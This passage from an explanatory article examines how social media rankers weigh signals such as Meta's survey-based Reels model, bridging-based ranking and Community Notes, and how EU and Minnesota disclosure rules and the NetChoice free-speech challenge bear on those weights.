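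Few videos get an answer, so Meta trains a small model to predict whether a user would answer yes. Its inputs include the main ranker's existing predictions and features of the user and the video. Its prediction is another input to the value model. Videos with a high predicted match get what Meta calls a "modest boost", and those with a low one move down in the ranking. Meta also uses the small model earlier, to find candidate videos.

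Social Media Today compared two different measures when it reported that the match between Meta's recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. The 48.3% is the precision of Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests, or how often users agreed that a video the rules picked as a match was one. The figure above 70% is the new model's accuracy, the share of all videos that it classified correctly.

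| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The figures imply that users considered about 39% of the videos in the test a match. A rule that called every video a mismatch would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules. Out of 1,000 videos, the earlier rules would have labeled about 369 as matches, about 178 of them correctly. The survey model would have labeled about 411 as matches, about 260 of them correctly. This is a real improvement in predicting survey answers, but it doesn't mean that 71.5% of the videos people see match their interests.

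The evidence about people's actual feeds comes from Meta's own account of A/B tests with more than 10 million users. The company reports 5.4% more high survey ratings, 6.84% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement.

Ratings and engagement rose together, so Meta didn't have to make the choice between them that it had faced with its earlier "bad for the world" model. The published account of the Reels model doesn't give the weight of a predicted yes, so outsiders can't tell how much engagement Meta would give up for better ratings.

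Meta also chose which question to ask viewers. A video can match a viewer's interests perfectly and still be false, as in Goodrow's flat-earth example, or leave them wishing they had spent less time on it. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time would probably favor different videos, and Meta would still have to decide whether a 3 out of 5 counts as a yes.

### Approval across divides

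Bridging-based ranking depends on who likes a post as well as how many people do. Ovadya and Thorburn define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for productive conflict without requiring everyone to agree. They consider the most promising signal to be diverse approval, meaning positive reactions from people who usually disagree.

In the next example, half of the users support party A and half support party B. The table shows the share of each group that approves of a post, using invented numbers.

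| Post | Party A | Party B | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on party B | 60% | 2% | 31% | 2% |
| Explanation of a tax plan | 25% | 20% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Cat video | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A ranker that uses the average puts the attack first, while one that uses the lower figure puts it last, however much party A's supporters enjoy it. The lower figure also doesn't depend on how many users support each party. If 80% of users supported party A, the attack's average would rise to about 48%, but its lower figure would still be 2%.

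In practice, a platform would probably add diverse approval to its existing score, and so would need a weight for it. If the score is the average plus b times the lower figure, the tax explanation overtakes the attack when

0.225 + 0.20b > 0.31 + 0.02b

or when b is above about 0.47. Bridging doesn't determine b. Somebody has to decide how much popularity to give up for approval from both sides.

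The best-known working case is Community Notes on X, where users write notes to add context to posts that might be misleading. The software shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints have rated it helpful. It infers those viewpoints from past ratings, and models each rating roughly as

rating = note's general helpfulness + rater's leniency + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

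Only the first term counts in the note's favor. Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters belong to one side. A note that 90% of that side and 10% of the other find helpful has 82% support overall, but its general helpfulness is only about 50%. A note that 80% of the larger side and 70% of the smaller side find helpful has slightly less support overall, at 79%, but its general helpfulness is about 75%.

Community Notes selects which notes appear under posts, a narrower task than ranking a feed. The evidence on feeds is weaker. In the 2024–25 experiment with five alternative rankers, the one that favored political posts with appeal to both parties didn't significantly reduce polarization on its own.

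The cat video's first place in the table illustrates one of the limits that Ovadya and Thorburn discuss. A ranker can collect approval from both sides by showing harmless posts unrelated to the dispute. A company could use diverse approval only for political posts, but it would then depend on software to recognize them, as Facebook did when it cut downstream MSI.

Both parties can also approve of an item because they share a prejudice against a minority. The designer therefore has to decide which groups count as the two sides, or leave that choice to an algorithm that looks for the strongest pattern in past ratings and may miss a small group. Some critics argue that societies shouldn't bridge every divide, because conflict can drive necessary change. Bridging can also advance one aim while setting back another. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention made people less hostile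 to the other party but more supportive of partisan violence.

Fake accounts are another danger, since someone who controls accounts on both sides can manufacture agreement. Competition may be a bigger obstacle, because if bridging lowers engagement at first, a company may lose users to a rival before it sees any long-term benefit.

### Letting users adjust the ranker

A company could avoid deciding for everybody by letting users say what they want. In October 2026 Meta announced "Your algorithm", a place on Facebook where users can add and manage the topics they want to see in Feed and Reels. When they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words. A large language model interprets the request, and the recommendations change within the same session.

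A request like this can express much more than a button can. For example, a user can ask for local politics without insults, which no combination of likes conveys clearly. But Meta combines the request with what it has inferred from the user's behavior, so it still has to decide what to do when the two conflict.

Suppose the user with the family photo asks for less politics but keeps commenting on political posts. With a comment weight of 10, the attack scored 0.45 and the photo 0.21. If her request halves the attack's score to 0.225, the attack still ranks above the photo. Meta hasn't said how much effect a request has, or how many people use the tool.

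Older controls have a poor record. Moehring and colleagues report that only a fraction of users adopt them, and that even for those users the controls often seem to have little or no effect on the feed. Alternative feeds also get little use when they are hard to find and understand. Making controls easier to find increases their use, so low use is partly a result of design and doesn't prove that people are content. Before the new tool appeared, Neowin noted in *Meta updates Facebook Reels with new recommendations engine and other features* that Meta had no switch for leaving its algorithmic feed permanently.

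Most people will therefore see whatever the default weights give them. Controls also address only what a user wants for herself. Even a perfect control would let people keep asking for attacks on the other side. In the Twitter audit, such attacks stayed about as common when users' own wishes decided the ranking.

### Disclosure in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets companies choose their own weights, but Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms of service, along with the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. It doesn't require them to disclose the numerical weights.

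The resulting disclosures lacked detail when Moehring and colleagues reviewed them in March 2025. Platforms listed many of the signals they used, but only TikTok and Snap gave any information about which ones counted most, and both put engagement first. No platform published the relative weights of its predictions or the metrics by which it judged its ranker. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, for instance, describes the steps from a shortlist of reels to a relevance score, but readers can't use it to work out how many likes a minute of viewing is worth.

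Articles 34 and 35 go beyond disclosure by requiring platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the systemic risks their services create, including through their recommenders, and take measures to reduce them. A company could in principle have to change a weight that spreads disinformation or harms vulnerable people. Neither article specifies how much of this harm a feed's benefits can justify, so companies, auditors and the European Commission have to argue about what is acceptable. By March 2025 the Commission had opened several inquiries involving recommender systems, and all were still pending.

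### What American disclosure rules would reveal

*Better Feeds*, a report by Moehring and colleagues for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes more specific duties for platforms in the United States. Platforms would have to list everything their formulas predict and say which quartile, by size, each weight falls in. The authors prefer quartiles because the raw numbers are hard to interpret and companies may call them trade secrets.

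Quartiles would hide large changes, though. On X's August 2026 list, replies, quotes and direct messages each had a weight of 5, and the next highest weight was 20, for copying a link. X could raise all three from 5 to 19 without changing any weight's position on the list. A high quartile can also mislead readers about a rare action, such as a report, unless the platform publishes how often the action occurs.

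Outsiders may learn more from the proposals on metrics, which would require platforms to publish how they measure long-term value to users and how they evaluate the teams that build their rankers. Platforms would also have to keep holdout groups for at least 12 months and publish the results. If outsiders knew that a team's only targets were visits and time spent, they would learn something important about its weights without seeing them. Because a company could publish one set of targets and use another, Moehring and colleagues recommend independent audits.

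The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024), which took effect on July 1, 2025, goes further than most states' laws. Its *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) require a platform to explain how it assesses the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how it weights both against other signals. The platform must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including how the change affected those users' viewing of content they consider high or low in quality. A similar rule in 2018 would have covered Facebook's tests of MSI.

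The act's definition of expressed preferences also involves a value judgment. The Minnesota Legislature (2024) separated comments and reshares from explicit preferences because people may also comment on or reshare content they consider low quality. Facebook had made nearly the opposite judgment when it gave a five-word comment 30 points.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, passed in 2026, keeps these duties and adds rules for children. Large platforms may not use the personal information of anyone aged 15 or younger to select that child's feed, except for posts by accounts the child has chosen to follow. Moehring and colleagues argue that personalization is the wrong thing to ban, since a personalized feed can also rely on surveys or stated preferences. Minnesota defines personal information so broadly that the law would apparently prohibit a feed based on a child's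 past survey answers. Another Minnesota bill, summarized by track.mn, follows the Knight-Georgetown proposals closely, with weights in quartile groups, long-term holdouts and independent audits.

### The free-speech objection

NetChoice (2025), a trade association for technology companies, sued over Minnesota's disclosure law the day before it took effect. The group argues that the law compels companies to express views they otherwise wouldn't and takes their trade secrets without compensation. In its complaint, NetChoice compares ranking to editorial decisions, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*.

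The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* that regulating how a platform ranks posts means regulating its speech. It warns that even a transparency rule carries an implicit threat, because officials may use what they learn to justify further regulation. A company that expects this may avoid hosting controversial speech. Giving researchers access to data also creates privacy risks. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, an academic partner of Facebook passed on user data for political targeting.

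The point about pressure is fair, since Moehring and colleagues say openly that they want disclosure to change companies' incentives. But publishing a weight is a much smaller burden than having to change it. The R Street Institute prefers competition between platforms and more tools for users, such as the add-on software that lets Bluesky users customize their feeds. These remedies also need information, because people can't easily choose between rankers if they don't know what each one rewards.

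Part of the legal question is whether a ranking expresses anything. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their content standards to decide what feeds show and in what order. Moehring and colleagues point out that the Court left open the case of algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". Later that year, a federal judge in California distinguished the parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view from functional parts, such as optimization for time spent, and allowed the state's restrictions on feeds for minors to take effect.

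If other courts follow that reasoning, a company's legal position will depend on how it chose its weights. Facebook's multiplier for friends, which reflected the company's view of what the feed was for, would have a stronger claim to protection than a comment weight that software found by maximizing visits. Companies have often defended their rankers by saying that they merely reflect what users do, but in court that defense could make the rankers easier to regulate.
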